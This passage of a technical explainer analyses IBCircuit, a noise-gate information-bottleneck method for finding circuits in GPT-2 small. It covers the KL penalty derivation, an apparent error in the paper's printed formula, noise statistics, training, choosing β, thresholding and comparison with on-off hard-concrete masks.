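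In both of these methods, a small network uses each node's vector to compute the probability of keeping it. A random draw then either keeps the vector or replaces it with noise. IBCircuit instead mixes signal and noise in a proportion that doesn't change between prompts, without such a network or draw.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) argued in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that the image method's Gaussian prior overestimates the information in early layers. In one of their examples, the heatmap for a broom spread out evenly and no longer showed the broom as they moved the gates from a deep layer of VGG-16 towards the input. Deep layers gave reasonable heatmaps, but these needed stretching to the size of the image, which makes sense only for networks that preserve the spatial layout.

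To fix this, they fit gates at a deep layer, found an input mask that produces the same deep activations, and used that mask to build a better prior for gates on the input. Keeping input features that the mask marks as fully relevant then adds no penalty. But the mean of this prior depends on the input, and the upper bound on mutual information requires the same prior for every input.

The stretching problem doesn't arise for language-model components, because each gate already belongs to a named head or edge. The overestimate could still matter, since IBCircuit gates heads in early layers as well as late ones. Bian and colleagues do not report how well a Gaussian fits the activations in early or late layers.

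### Matching the mean and variance

For a component with activation h, the gate passes on

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε, with ε drawn from N(μ, σ²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that component's activations over a batch of prompts. An activation is a vector, but the reasoning is easier to follow with a single number.

Suppose the activations of heads A and B are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. The table shows how much information each head passes at λ = 0.5 when both receive noise with a standard deviation of 1, and when each receives noise with the same standard deviation as its activations. The worked numbers from here on are calculated from the formulas, with made-up activations where needed, not taken from the papers.

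| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the activation | 0.1 | 10 |
| Information with the same noise for both (nats) | 0.005 | 2.308 |
| Information with matched noise (nats) | 0.347 | 0.347 |

With the same noise for both heads, λ = 0.5 would mean almost closed for A and wide open for B, so ranking heads by λ would be pointless. The shared noise would also distort the output term. Closing A's gate would send fluctuations ten times their normal size into the later layers, which could make A look important only because its noise was so large. Closing B's gate would leave a tenth of its normal variation.

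The mean of the noise also matters, because later layers may depend on a head's average activation. If a head's activation varies slightly around 20, noise centred on zero removes that constant, which is probably why Wang and colleagues' replacement of activations with zeros worked poorly. Noise centred on 20 keeps the constant and removes only the variation that depends on the prompt.

The noised activation has the right mean at every setting of the gate, but it has the right variance only when the gate is fully open or fully closed. Since the signal and the noise are independent, their variances add:

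Var(ĥ) = λ²σ² + (1 − λ)²σ² = (1 − 2λ(1 − λ))σ²

At λ = 0.5, the noised output has half the original variance, so its standard deviation falls to about 71% of normal. Schulz and colleagues warn that the noised features generally do not keep the original mean and variance, because in their method λ depends on the input. But the variance falls even when λ is constant. A half-open gate therefore makes a component's output vary less than usual, as well as carry less information.

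Multiplying the deviation from the mean by a and the noise by √(1 − a²) would avoid this, since the squares of these weights add up to 1. All the noise methods described above use the simpler linear mix.

### The information term in closed form

For a given clean activation h, the noised activation is Gaussian with mean λh + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The prior is the noise distribution itself, N(μ, σ²). The KL divergence of a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s from this prior is

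ln(σ/s) + (s² + (m − μ)²)/(2σ²) − ½

With s = (1 − λ)σ, the logarithm becomes −ln(1 − λ). The difference m − μ is λ(h − μ), so the result is

KL = −ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² − 1)/2 + λ²(h − μ)²/(2σ²)

Bian and colleagues derive the same expression for one component. The first two terms depend only on how much the gate has reduced the noise. The third is larger on prompts where the activation is far from its mean, because those prompts are the easiest to distinguish from the rest using a noisy reading.

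Averaged over prompts, (h − μ)² is σ² by the definition of variance. The average penalty is therefore

−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² − 1)/2 + λ²/2 = −ln(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ)

If the activation is Gaussian, there is also an exact formula for the information that passes. The signal has variance λ²σ² and the noise has variance (1 − λ)²σ², so the standard result for a Gaussian channel gives

I = ½ ln(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²)

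| λ | Average penalty (nats) | Exact information (nats) | Noised variance as a share of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.199 | 1.151 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 2.213 | 2.203 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 4.595 | 0.98 |

The penalty exceeds the exact information only because the noised activations have less variance than the prior, whose variance is σ². The gap equals the KL divergence between the two distributions. It is largest at λ = 0.5, where it is 0.097 nats, and falls to 0.009 nats at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9. That is negligible at 0.9, where the exact information is 2.2 nats, but it more than doubles the estimate at 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the penalty approaches three times the exact information. The gap would be zero for the variance-preserving mix.

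The penalty also rises very steeply as a gate approaches fully open (λ = 1). Moving a gate from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.38 nats, more than moving it from 0 to 0.9. Even the gate on a head that is essential to the behaviour will therefore usually settle below 1.

If μ and σ² are computed from the same activations that the penalty averages over, the average penalty does not contain h, μ or σ. Every component then has the same penalty at the same λ, whether its activation encodes the answer or something irrelevant. The information term pushes all gates towards closed in the same way, and only the output term distinguishes between heads. Without the output term, exact calibration and equal starting weights would make all the gates change identically, so they would give no ranking.

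Schulz and colleagues report an average penalty of 2.500 per element before training, but the closed form gives 5.00 nats for their initial λ of about 0.993. The reason for the factor of two is unclear, and converting to bits would widen the gap. If β were doubled to compensate, the same image regions would score highest, but the discrepancy is another obstacle to reusing a value of β across implementations.

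### The error in the printed formula

To get from one component to many, Bian and colleagues average the correct expression over n components. They then define

A = −Σ(1 − λᵢ) and B = Σ λᵢ(hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

and print the average as

−(log A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/(2n)

This expression appears in the main text (equation 9) and at the end of the derivation (equation 28), but it does not follow from the expression for one component (equation 24). Each 1 − λᵢ is positive, so A is negative and has no real logarithm. Removing the minus sign from A makes the formula computable, but it still has the logarithm of a sum where there should be a sum of logarithms. Squaring A and B also introduces products between different components, and the −1 appears once when it should appear n times.

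A is −0.6 for two heads with uncorrelated activations and λ values of 0.5 and 0.9. The next table compares the correct average with the printed formula without its minus sign.

| Part of the formula | Correct average | Printed formula, minus sign removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1.498 | 0.255 |
| Remaining noise | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Signal | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Constant | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| Total (nats) | 1.328 | 0.360 |

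The mismatch is much worse with many heads. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have the same λ and uncorrelated activations, the formula without the minus sign gives about 72 nats when every gate is closed, 18 at λ = 0.5 and 1.1 at λ = 0.9. Its minimum is near λ = 0.99. An information term should be zero when no information passes, but minimising this one would push the gates open.

The likely source of the sums is the work on graphs. Lee and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both use, for a graph with N nodes,

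−½ log A + A/(2N) + B²/(2N), with A = Σ(1 − λⱼ)² and B = Σ λⱼ(hⱼ − μ)/σ

A is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The formula is correct, up to a constant, if the bottleneck is the *sum* of the node vectors and all nodes share one mean and variance. The sum of N independent noise draws has variance Nσ², and the noised sum, given the clean vectors, has variance Aσ². Putting these into the KL divergence between two Gaussians gives the three terms above plus ½ log N − ½. Neither paper includes this constant. Omitting it doesn't affect training, but the expression can then be negative, so it can't be an upper bound on mutual information.

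IBCircuit's formula has the same B² term and nearly the same A terms, except that the squaring is outside the sum and the logarithm has a different coefficient. Bian and colleagues also credit the 2021 paper by Yu and colleagues for their proof about irrelevant components. The printed formula therefore looks like a mixture of the per-component average and the graph version, though Bian and colleagues do not describe it that way.

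Even a correct copy of the graph formula would suit a transformer poorly. The right quantity is the average of the separate divergences. For the two heads above, the graph formula gives a total of 0.850 nats, against 2.656 for the two separate gates, because noise from the half-open head helps to hide the other head's signal in the sum. But heads can write in different directions of the residual stream, where one head's noise doesn't hide another's signal. They also have different means and variances, and a later head may read an earlier one before anything from the later head's own layer joins the sum.

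Confirming which formula produced the published results would require checking the released code. The comparison here covers only the printed equations, not that code or the version in CircuitKIT. However, Bian and colleagues found that raising the trade-off coefficient lowered the average λ, as the correct formula would. That result is hard to reconcile with a loss that drove the gates towards 0.99. The error may well be confined to the paper, but anyone who implements the method from the text should apply the single-component formula to each component and add up the results.

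### Choosing what to measure

Bian and colleagues compute each component's μ and σ² "from batch activations". They do not specify whether each dimension has its own mean and variance, which token positions are included, or whether the activations come from a clean or a noised run of the model. These choices affect the noise and, in some cases, change the meaning of λ.

An attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each token position, which a linear map turns into a contribution to the residual stream. Schulz and colleagues measured each feature's statistics separately. Suppose instead that all the dimensions of a head share one variance, and that two of them have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 around the same mean. Pooling these two gives a shared standard deviation of about 7.1. At λ = 0.5 the large dimension then passes 0.549 nats and the small one about 0.0001, whereas with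 separate statistics each would pass 0.347. If the small dimension identified the right name, λ would have to be much higher to keep the output the same. The average penalty at λ = 0.5 would be 0.443 nats per dimension either way, so it would not show that the small dimension had lost almost all its information.

A mean shared across dimensions is no better. If one dimension stays near 20 and another near −20, their shared mean is about zero and their shared standard deviation is about 20. Closing the gate then replaces two nearly constant values with very strong noise. Computing a separate mean and standard deviation for each dimension seems clearly preferable and takes little compute.

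One also has to decide whether to sum or average the penalty over dimensions. With 64 dimensions at λ = 0.5, the sum is 28.4 nats and the average is 0.443 nats, so the choice changes the effective value of β by a factor of 64.

Token positions raise a similar problem. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma. Imagine a head that always outputs 5 at the last token and 0 everywhere else, whatever the names are. Its output contains no information about the prompt. Pooling all positions gives a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 1.29, so the penalty at λ = 0.5 is again 0.443 nats per position on average. Closing the gate would replace the constant 5 with noise centred 3.6 standard deviations away from it, and the head could seem important only because the noise was so different from its output.

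Computing separate statistics for each position would solve this, because the variance at each position would be zero and the noise would reproduce the constant. This requires tokens to line up across prompts, which is feasible with a fixed template in which every name is one token. In prompts of different lengths, tokens would need to be matched by role, such as "the second name" or "the last token".

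Schulz and colleagues added noise at one layer, with nothing noisy before it, so that layer produced the same activations in the clean and noised runs. With gates throughout a transformer, noise on an early head changes what later heads compute. The penalty should then use the activation h that a head produces in the noised run, because later gates never receive the clean signal. If it does, and the prior is the same for every prompt, the divergences at the separate gates add up to the divergence for the whole set, and the sum is a valid upper bound.

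The statistics μ and σ² can be computed from clean or noised runs. Computing them once from clean runs over many prompts gives a fixed prior and makes a closed gate's output resemble the intact model's normal activity, but a late head's mean and variance may change once the early heads are noisy. Statistics from noised runs reflect these changes, but the prior then shifts during training. Gradient descent could also lower the penalty by changing σ instead of closing gates, unless the implementation treats μ and σ as constants when it computes gradients.

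Noise on earlier heads also loosens the bound. If it accounts for half of a late head's variance, and all variables are Gaussian, the head passes 0.144 nats about the prompt at λ = 0.5. The penalty is still 0.443 nats, because it includes all variation in h, even the part that is noise.

An edge gate mixes the source component's activation with noise that has the source's statistics. Bian and colleagues write this noise as εⱼ, indexed by the source j but not the destination. If two edges from the same source shared one noise draw, later layers could in principle cancel it. For example, gates at 0.5 and 0.9 give the signals 0.5h + 0.5ε and 0.9h + 0.1ε, and subtracting a fifth of the first from the second leaves exactly 0.8h. The two edges together would pass the activation perfectly, but their penalties would total only 2.656 nats. Each edge therefore needs its own independent draw for the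 sum of penalties to be an upper bound on the information passed.

### When activations are not Gaussian or independent

Schulz and colleagues considered the Gaussian assumption reasonable because activations after linear or convolutional layers tend to be roughly Gaussian. A head's output also comes from a linear map, but attention can switch between a few very different tokens, so the outputs of a head that copies names might form several separate clusters.

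The average penalty is the same for any distribution with a given mean and variance, but the true information also depends on the distribution's shape. For a given variance and Gaussian noise, a Gaussian signal transmits the most information, so the bound still holds for other shapes but is looser.

Suppose an activation is one standard deviation above its mean when the answer is Mary and one below when it is John, with both equally likely. At λ = 0.5 it passes about 0.337 nats, close to the Gaussian value of 0.347. At λ = 0.9 the noise is small enough that the two values hardly ever overlap, and the activation passes the full 0.693 nats, or one bit. The penalty is 2.213 nats, more than three times as much, and at λ = 0.99 it rises to 4.595 nats for the same one bit. Once the two values are easy to tell apart, raising λ further only adds to the penalty, unless later layers need a cleaner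 signal than is necessary to distinguish the values.

The penalty overstates the information in rare signals even more. Suppose a head outputs 10 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Even a perfect reading of this output gives only 0.056 nats of information on average. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is 12.7 nats on the rare prompt and 0.319 nats on each of the others. The average penalty is 0.443 nats, about eight times the information.

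Such a head also shows why estimating the noise from small batches is risky. A batch of 20 prompts would miss the rare event 82% of the time. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the formula would divide by zero unless the implementation set a minimum. With statistics from a large fixed set of prompts, the estimate would be zero only for components whose output never varies, and those carry no information about the prompt.

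Correlation between dimensions has a similar effect on the bound. If two dimensions of a Gaussian head always have the same value, then at λ = 0.5 they amount to two noisy readings of one number and together pass 0.549 nats. Adding their exact information separately gives 0.693 nats, and adding their penalties gives 0.886. The size of this overestimate differs from head to head while the penalty stays the same, which makes heads harder to compare. Drawing noise with the same correlations as the activations would lower the penalty for this pair to 0.443 nats, but it requires estimating a 64 × 64 covariance matrix for every head.

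Correlations between heads also affect the output term. If two heads always write opposite values to the residual stream, their contributions cancel and later layers receive nothing from the pair. Independent noise doesn't cancel this way, so closing both gates adds fluctuations with a variance of 2σ² where the intact model had none. The noise matches each head but not their sum, and the loss can favour keeping both gates open just to avoid it. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which work against the heads that copy the correct name, may be a partial example. Duplicated heads have the opposite problem, because their independent noises partly average out.

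## Placing the gates, training them and cutting out the subnetwork

Finding a subnetwork is an ordinary training run in which only the gates change. Bian and colleagues store one trainable number ω for each gate and compute the gate weight with the sigmoid function, λ = 1/(1 + e^(−ω)), which keeps λ strictly between 0 and 1. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Freeze the model's weights and choose the prompts that define the behaviour.
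2. Run the unmodified model on those prompts. Save its output distributions and the mean and variance of each component's activations.
3. Attach a gate to every component and give each ω a starting value.
4. Run the model again with the gates in place, drawing fresh noise for each component.
5. Compute the output term from the two sets of outputs and the information term from the gate weights and activations.
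6. Change the ω values to lower the loss, then go back to step 4.
7. When training ends, rank the components by λ and keep the top k.

```
freeze(model)
y, mu, sigma = run_clean(model, prompts)
omega = starting_values(number_of_gates)

repeat T times:
    lam = sigmoid(omega)
    y_c, h = run_noised(model, prompts, lam, mu, sigma)
    loss = mean(KL(y, y_c)) + beta * mean(info(lam, h, mu, sigma))
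    omega = adam_step(omega, gradient(loss, omega))

circuit = components with the k largest lam
```

The clean run happens only once, because the weights never change. Every later step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole frozen model, since the gradient must reach the gates in the first layer from the output.

### Where the gates go

The placement determines what kind of answer the method can give, as well as how many gates there are to train.

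| Placement | What one gate controls | Gates in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (IBCircuit) | the output of one head | 144 |
| Heads and MLP layers (CircuitKIT) | the output of one head or one MLP layer | 156 |
| Edges (IBCircuit) | one link between two components | 32,491 |
| Neurons (CircuitKIT, default) | one channel of a head, or one dimension of an MLP layer's output | 18,432 |
| Neurons (CircuitKIT, hidden-unit option) | one channel of a head, or one hidden unit of an MLP layer | 46,080 |

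At node level, Bian and colleagues gate the attention heads but not the MLP layers. The result shows which heads the behaviour needs when all 12 MLP layers are working normally, but not which MLP layers matter. Four of the eleven components in the greater-than circuit found by hand are MLP layers, so gates on heads can recover at most the other seven. A list of heads also doesn't show which later components use each head's output. CircuitKIT does gate the MLP layers at node level, so its results with IBCircuit are not a direct replication of the original experiments.

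Edge gates show the routes information takes between components. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values supply what it copies. IBCircuit treats the query, key and value inputs separately, so an edge circuit can distinguish a head that changes which positions a later head attends to from one that changes what the later head copies.

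Bian and colleagues give no edge total for GPT-2 small, but one can calculate it. Counting layers from zero, 1 + 13l outputs precede layer l (the embedding, plus 12 heads and an MLP for each earlier layer). Each of these outputs has an edge to each of the layer's 36 query, key and value inputs and to its MLP, which also receives an edge from each of the 12 heads in the same layer. Over 12 layers this gives 31,320 edges into heads and 1,014 into MLPs, and another 157 edges run to the final output, for a total of 32,491. The same method gives exactly the published total of 2,235,025 for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads.

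The paper's own definition is slightly narrower than this rule. It lists only query, key, value and MLP inputs as receiving ends, and connects each one only to earlier layers. Taken literally, it omits the links to the final output and those from heads to the MLP in their own layer, which would give GPT-2 small 32,190 edges. The 157 output links are few but important, because the heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task write directly to the output. Without gates on those links, the method could not test whether the model needs that direct contribution. Judging by the XL total, the code probably does gate them, unless that figure came from a comparison method's code.

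CircuitKIT added neuron gates and uses them by default in its version of IBCircuit. Seth and colleagues wanted to score the same units that their pruning and fine-tuning tools act on. By default, an MLP "neuron" is one of the 768 dimensions in which the layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. An option switches to the layer's 3,072 hidden units, which are what most researchers mean by the word and are easier to interpret because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The 64 channels of a head have no such natural axes. One could rotate them and undo the rotation in the head's output map, which would leave the model the same but change the gate weights.

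The totals in the CircuitKIT paper show that "neuron" doesn't have a fixed meaning. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers and a width of 1,536, the paper reports an IBCircuit run over 43,008 neurons. That equals 28 × 1,536, which is enough for the attention channels or the MLP dimensions but not both, so the run seems to have gated only one of the two. For Llama-3.2-1B, which was run with a different method, the total of 1,179,648 works out only if each head has 2,048 neurons, the width of the residual stream, instead of its 64 channels.

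In all of these placements, each gate applies the same weight to its component at every token in the prompt, so a head that matters only at the second "John" is weighted the same at all the other tokens.

### The published settings

| | IBCircuit, heads | IBCircuit, edges | CircuitKIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | not given |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.1, after 200 warm-up steps | not given |
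| Epochs | 1,300 | 3,000 | 1,000 by default |
| β | 1 | 0.01 to 1 | separate weights on both terms |
| Batch | not given | not given | all prompts at once |

An epoch is one pass through the training prompts. During warm-up, the learning rate rises gradually to its full value, which probably keeps the 32,000 gates from all moving far before the gradients are informative.

These runs are long compared with the number of steps needed to open a gate. Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so ω moves by roughly the learning rate at every step as long as the gradient keeps its sign. Opening a gate from 0.5 to 0.99 means raising ω by 4.6, which takes about 92 steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

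How fast a gate moves under Adam therefore depends more on how consistent its gradient is than on how large it is. The gradient for an important head's gate keeps the same sign regardless of the noise sampled at each step, while the gradient for a marginal head's gate changes sign from sample to sample, so the gate drifts. This may be why training without the information term still ranked the heads fairly well.

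Bian and colleagues do not give the starting gate weights, which could affect the result. The image method of Schulz and colleagues started at λ ≈ 0.993, so the first gradients reflected the effect of a little noise on a working network. If all 144 heads start at 0.5, every head is half noise from the first step and the model may no longer do the task. The early gradients then reflect what would repair a broken model, which need not involve the heads that matter in a working one.

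Training can also start from scores computed by a faster method. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) tried this with a related technique that trains masks on edges, starting from attribution scores, which are quick gradient-based estimates of each edge's importance. The resulting circuits were better than those of the attribution baseline, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting scores from the effect of training masks. Nobody seems to have published the same test for noise gates.

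On GPT-2 small, CircuitKIT's version took 63 seconds to find and evaluate a circuit of heads and MLP layers for the indirect-object task, using 256 prompts for each stage. Trying several seeds and values of β takes little time at this scale.

### Choosing β

Bian and colleagues trained gates on the indirect-object task with a range of values for β. For the same number of training steps, a larger β gave a lower average gate weight and a larger KL divergence from the full model. They recommend no particular value, leaving users to choose based on whether they care more about a small circuit or a close match to the full model's output.

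They also describe the lower average as a sparser circuit, which doesn't quite follow. An average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the gates are open and the rest shut, but it could also mean that every gate is at 0.3, which wouldn't identify a subnetwork.

A simplified calculation shows how a single gate responds to β. A gate at λ changes its component's activation by (1 − λ)(ε − h), and for small disturbances the KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance. Suppose, then, that closing the gate on a head adds d nats to the average divergence, and that partly closing it adds d(1 − λ)². Suppose also that the heads act separately, and that the information term is the average over 144 heads of the penalty −ln(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ). Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

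288 d/β = λ(3 − 2λ)/(1 − λ)²

The table lists the gate weights that solve this equation.

| KL added by closing the gate (nats) | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Raising β lowers every weight, as in the published sweep. The weights also change gradually with importance, so if a model's heads range smoothly from vital to useless, no value of β will separate their gates into two groups.

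The order of the heads is the same in every column. If heads acted separately, β would have no effect on a top-k cut once training had converged. In a real model it can matter because one head can do the same job as another. With a small β, training measures each head's importance in a nearly intact model, where a duplicate may make the head look dispensable. With a large β, most of the other heads are noisy too, which is closer to the conditions in a small subnetwork after the cut.

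This is a good reason to use a larger β when looking for a smaller circuit, as Bian and colleagues did for edges. Their edge results at different sizes therefore come from separately tuned training runs, whereas a method that scores every edge once gets circuits of every size from a single ranking.

A value of β does not carry over from heads to edges. If the information term averages over the gates, the same β penalizes each edge of GPT-2 small 226 times less than each head. In the simplified model with n gates, a gate settles at 0.5 when closing it would add 2β/n nats. One could therefore choose β so that a gate with the smallest effect worth keeping settles at 0.5. If that effect is 0.01 nats, the β for the model's 144 heads is about 144 × 0.01/2, or 0.72. This is only a first guess, since real heads interact and implementations scale the penalty differently.

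### Cutting at k

Training gives each component a gate weight between 0 and 1, and a threshold τ then determines which components form the circuit. Bian and colleagues choose a size k and set τ to the lowest value that leaves no more than k gate weights above it. Without ties, τ equals the (k+1)th largest weight, so exactly k components remain. If the kth and (k+1)th weights are equal, the threshold removes both components.

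The threshold does not indicate how open the kept gates are. Depending on the run, the top 20 heads might all have gates above 0.9 or include several with gates at 0.1. In CircuitKIT, the user sets the fraction of units to remove instead of k. Its experiments mostly use 0.3, which keeps about 70% of the units, a much larger share than the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit found by hand.

The following gate weights are invented for illustration.

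| Head | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A cut at k = 3 or k = 6 falls in a wide gap between weights. At k = 4 the cut keeps D and drops E, although their weights differ by only 0.03 and another run could easily swap them. Both passed roughly half their signal in training, but after the cut D passes all of it and E passes none. If D, E and F carry copies of the same information, keeping D may be enough. If each supplies a different part, the noised model had all three parts in weakened form, but the cut subnetwork is missing two.

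Heads that suppress the right answer make the effect of the cut more uncertain. A gate at 0.5 on head 10.7 of GPT-2 small would roughly halve its suppression of the correct name. The cut then either restores the full suppression, which lowers the logit difference, or removes it, which raises the difference.

Training replaces a closed head's output with Gaussian noise, but when Bian and colleagues test a circuit, they overwrite the dropped heads with activations from randomly chosen contrast prompts. These activations may carry a wrong name, which noise does not, so a subnetwork that works with noise can fail when tested with them.

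At edge level, ranking by weight can also keep edges that have no path to the output. Suppose an edge into head Y has a weight of 0.8 and the only useful edge out of Y has a weight of 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the first edge but drops the second, so the first no longer contributes to the output. Removing such edges does not reduce performance and gives a more accurate count of the circuit's size.

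*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) avoids most of these problems by comparing circuits before any cut. Sun calls a map from edges to real numbers a *soft circuit* and a map from edges to 0 or 1 a *hard circuit*, and notes that hard circuits may depend heavily on the metric and the threshold. Sun compares soft circuits by the rank correlation between their edge scores, which needs no threshold. For Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 edges, Sun did need hard circuits and kept the top 200 edges, a method Sun calls naive but says works well in practice.

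Sun's scores measure the effect of removing one edge at a time. They are not gate weights, so good results from a top-200 cut on them do not show that cutting trained gates works equally well. But the advice to compare whole rankings applies to both scores and gate weights. Another way to close the gap is to train gates that end at exactly 0 or 1.

### How training fails

Most of the failures below are inferred from the loss and the gate equation. Bian and colleagues report no failed runs, and Seth and colleagues document only the growth in memory.

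When every gate shuts, the average λ goes to zero and the divergence rises to its value with all gates closed, which is worth measuring before training as a reference. The usual cause is probably too large a β. Schulz and colleagues saw this failure in image classifiers, but in language models it is only likely. Shut gates can be slow to recover because the gradient on ω contains the factor λ(1 − λ), which is 0.25 at λ = 0.5 but about 0.01 at λ = 0.01. Adam corrects for a small gradient, but not for one dominated by noise.

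When every gate opens, the divergence is close to zero and all the weights are close to 1. Either a β that is too small or IBCircuit's misprinted information formula with only the minus sign corrected would cause this. Raising β distinguishes the two causes, because it closes the gates if β was too small and opens them further if the formula is wrong.

Weights may bunch in the middle because the gates are still near a starting value of 0.5, in which case more training will spread them out. If they remain there after more training, many components probably matter to a similar degree, and a small circuit may not exist for that behaviour and gate placement. A small gap between the kth and (k+1)th weights is a warning sign, especially when it is smaller than the typical difference between two runs.

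A noised model can match the full model closely and still yield a poor subnetwork. The divergence in the published β sweep appears to come from the noised model during training, so it doesn't measure how closely the subnetwork matches the full model after the cut. Computing the divergence again on the same prompts after the cut does measure this. If the divergence rises sharply, one can try increasing k, moving the cut to a wider gap, or retraining with a larger β.

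Nobody has published how much the results vary with the random seed. Bian and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used. Seth and colleagues ran IBCircuit with a single seed. They did repeat circuit discovery on three resampled sets of prompts, but with an attribution method instead. Some variation is likely, since the seed determines the noise draws and possibly the starting values.

Measurements of the overlap between circuits should account for circuit size, because circuits that include a larger share of the model's components overlap more by chance. A common measure is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 would score about 0.10, while two random sets of 70% of the components would score about 0.54. The attribution method's scores of 0.80 to 0.92 at the 70% setting are therefore well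 above chance, but less impressive than they would be if the chance score were near zero.

The choice of prompts probably matters more than the seed. Sun computed a soft circuit for each of 64 kinds of addition problem, differing only in how many digits the two numbers had. Grouping circuits with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five families, and even 8-digit plus 1-digit problems and 8-digit plus 2-digit problems fell into different families. Gates trained on a mixture of these problems would have to fit several rankings at once, so a batch with a different mixture could produce a different circuit. This evidence also comes from single-edge scores, not trained gates.

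Memory is the documented limit on training the gates. CircuitKIT trains them on all prompts in one batch, and the backward pass needs every layer's activations for every prompt, so memory use grows with model size. Seth and colleagues give this as the reason for comparing their six main methods on GPT-2 small. They did run IBCircuit on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the limit depends on hardware and batch size.

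Edge gates add more computation because all heads in a layer read the same vector in an ordinary run, but with a gate on every edge, GPT-2 small needs a separate mixture for each of 445 inputs, counting the final output. Drawing independent noise for every edge would take about 25 million random numbers per token. Drawing noise once per input, with the combined mean and variance, takes only about 342,000. The effect is the same because each input receives only the sum of its edges, and the sum of independent Gaussian noises is also Gaussian.

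Because the loss is an average over prompts, training doesn't require one large batch either. One can process the prompts in small groups and add up the gradients before each update, provided that the noise statistics come from the full set. In related work, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* operated at a much larger scale, training edge masks on as many as 100,000 examples and applying the technique to Code Llama-13B.

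## Choosing between noise gates, on-off masks and patching scores

A noise gate usually ends training partly open, and extracting the subnetwork then means rounding it to fully open or shut. On-off masks avoid most of that rounding by training each gate to end at exactly 0 or 1. Patching methods overwrite activations, measure or estimate how much the output changes, and rank components by that change, without training any gates.

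### How on-off masks work

Gradient descent can't adjust a plain switch, because a switch has no slope. The *hard-concrete distribution* gets round this by making the gate random during training. Each gate has a trainable number ω, as a noise gate does, and every training step draws a fresh u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid( (ω + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / T )

z = min( 1, max( 0, 1.2s − 0.1 ) )

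The temperature T is usually 2/3. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips whatever falls outside 0 to 1, so z is often exactly 0 or 1. At ω = 0, z is 0 on 17% of draws and 1 on another 17%. On the other 66%, the gate is partly open and the output term can pass a gradient back to ω. At ω = 3, the gate is fully open on 80% of draws and fully shut on 1%.

The component then outputs zh + (1 − z)r, where h is its activation and r is a replacement. This is the noise gate's formula with r in place of the noise and a random z in place of the fixed λ.

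The number of open gates jumps from draw to draw, but its expected value is smooth:

E[number open] = Σ sigmoid(ωᵢ + 1.6)

Each term is the probability that one gate is not fully shut, and the constant 1.6 is T ln 11. Adding β times this sum to the output term gives a loss that penalizes the expected number of components kept.

Cao, Sanh and Rush used on-off masks in 2021 for *subnetwork probing*, which looks for a subnetwork inside a pretrained model that already performs a linguistic task. Bian and colleagues compare IBCircuit with a version that has one mask per attention head.

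*Edge pruning* (2024) puts a mask on every edge and fills the closed edges with activations from a contrast prompt. The user sets a target size instead of β. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) writes this target as a minimum share of edges to close. Bian and colleagues start from nearly the same constraint before they turn to the bottleneck. Edge pruning keeps the constraint in the training loss, as a penalty that grows while too few edges are closed.

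### Charging for a count or for nats

The information term for a noise gate at λ = 0.5 is 0.44 nats per dimension. An on-off gate with the same ω also passes half the signal on average, and its count penalty is 0.83 of a component, the probability that the gate isn't fully shut. That penalty applies to a whole head, however many dimensions the head has.

The next table shows both penalties as a gate opens. The "push" is the slope of the penalty with respect to ω, which is how strongly the penalty pushes the gate toward closing during gradient descent.

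| ω | λ | Information term (nats per dimension) | Its push | Count penalty (components) | Its push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.198 | 0.159 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.443 | 0.500 | 0.832 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.003 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 6.000 | 1.000 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

The information term pushes wide-open gates hardest to close and hardly pushes nearly shut ones, while the count penalty does the reverse. An important on-off gate can therefore open fully with almost no added penalty, unlike a noise gate. The count penalty keeps pushing a marginal on-off gate until it shuts.

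With calibrated noise, neither the penalty on nats nor the penalty on components depends on what a component's activation encodes, so in practice they differ mostly in how strongly they push on the gate at different points in its range.

### How patching works

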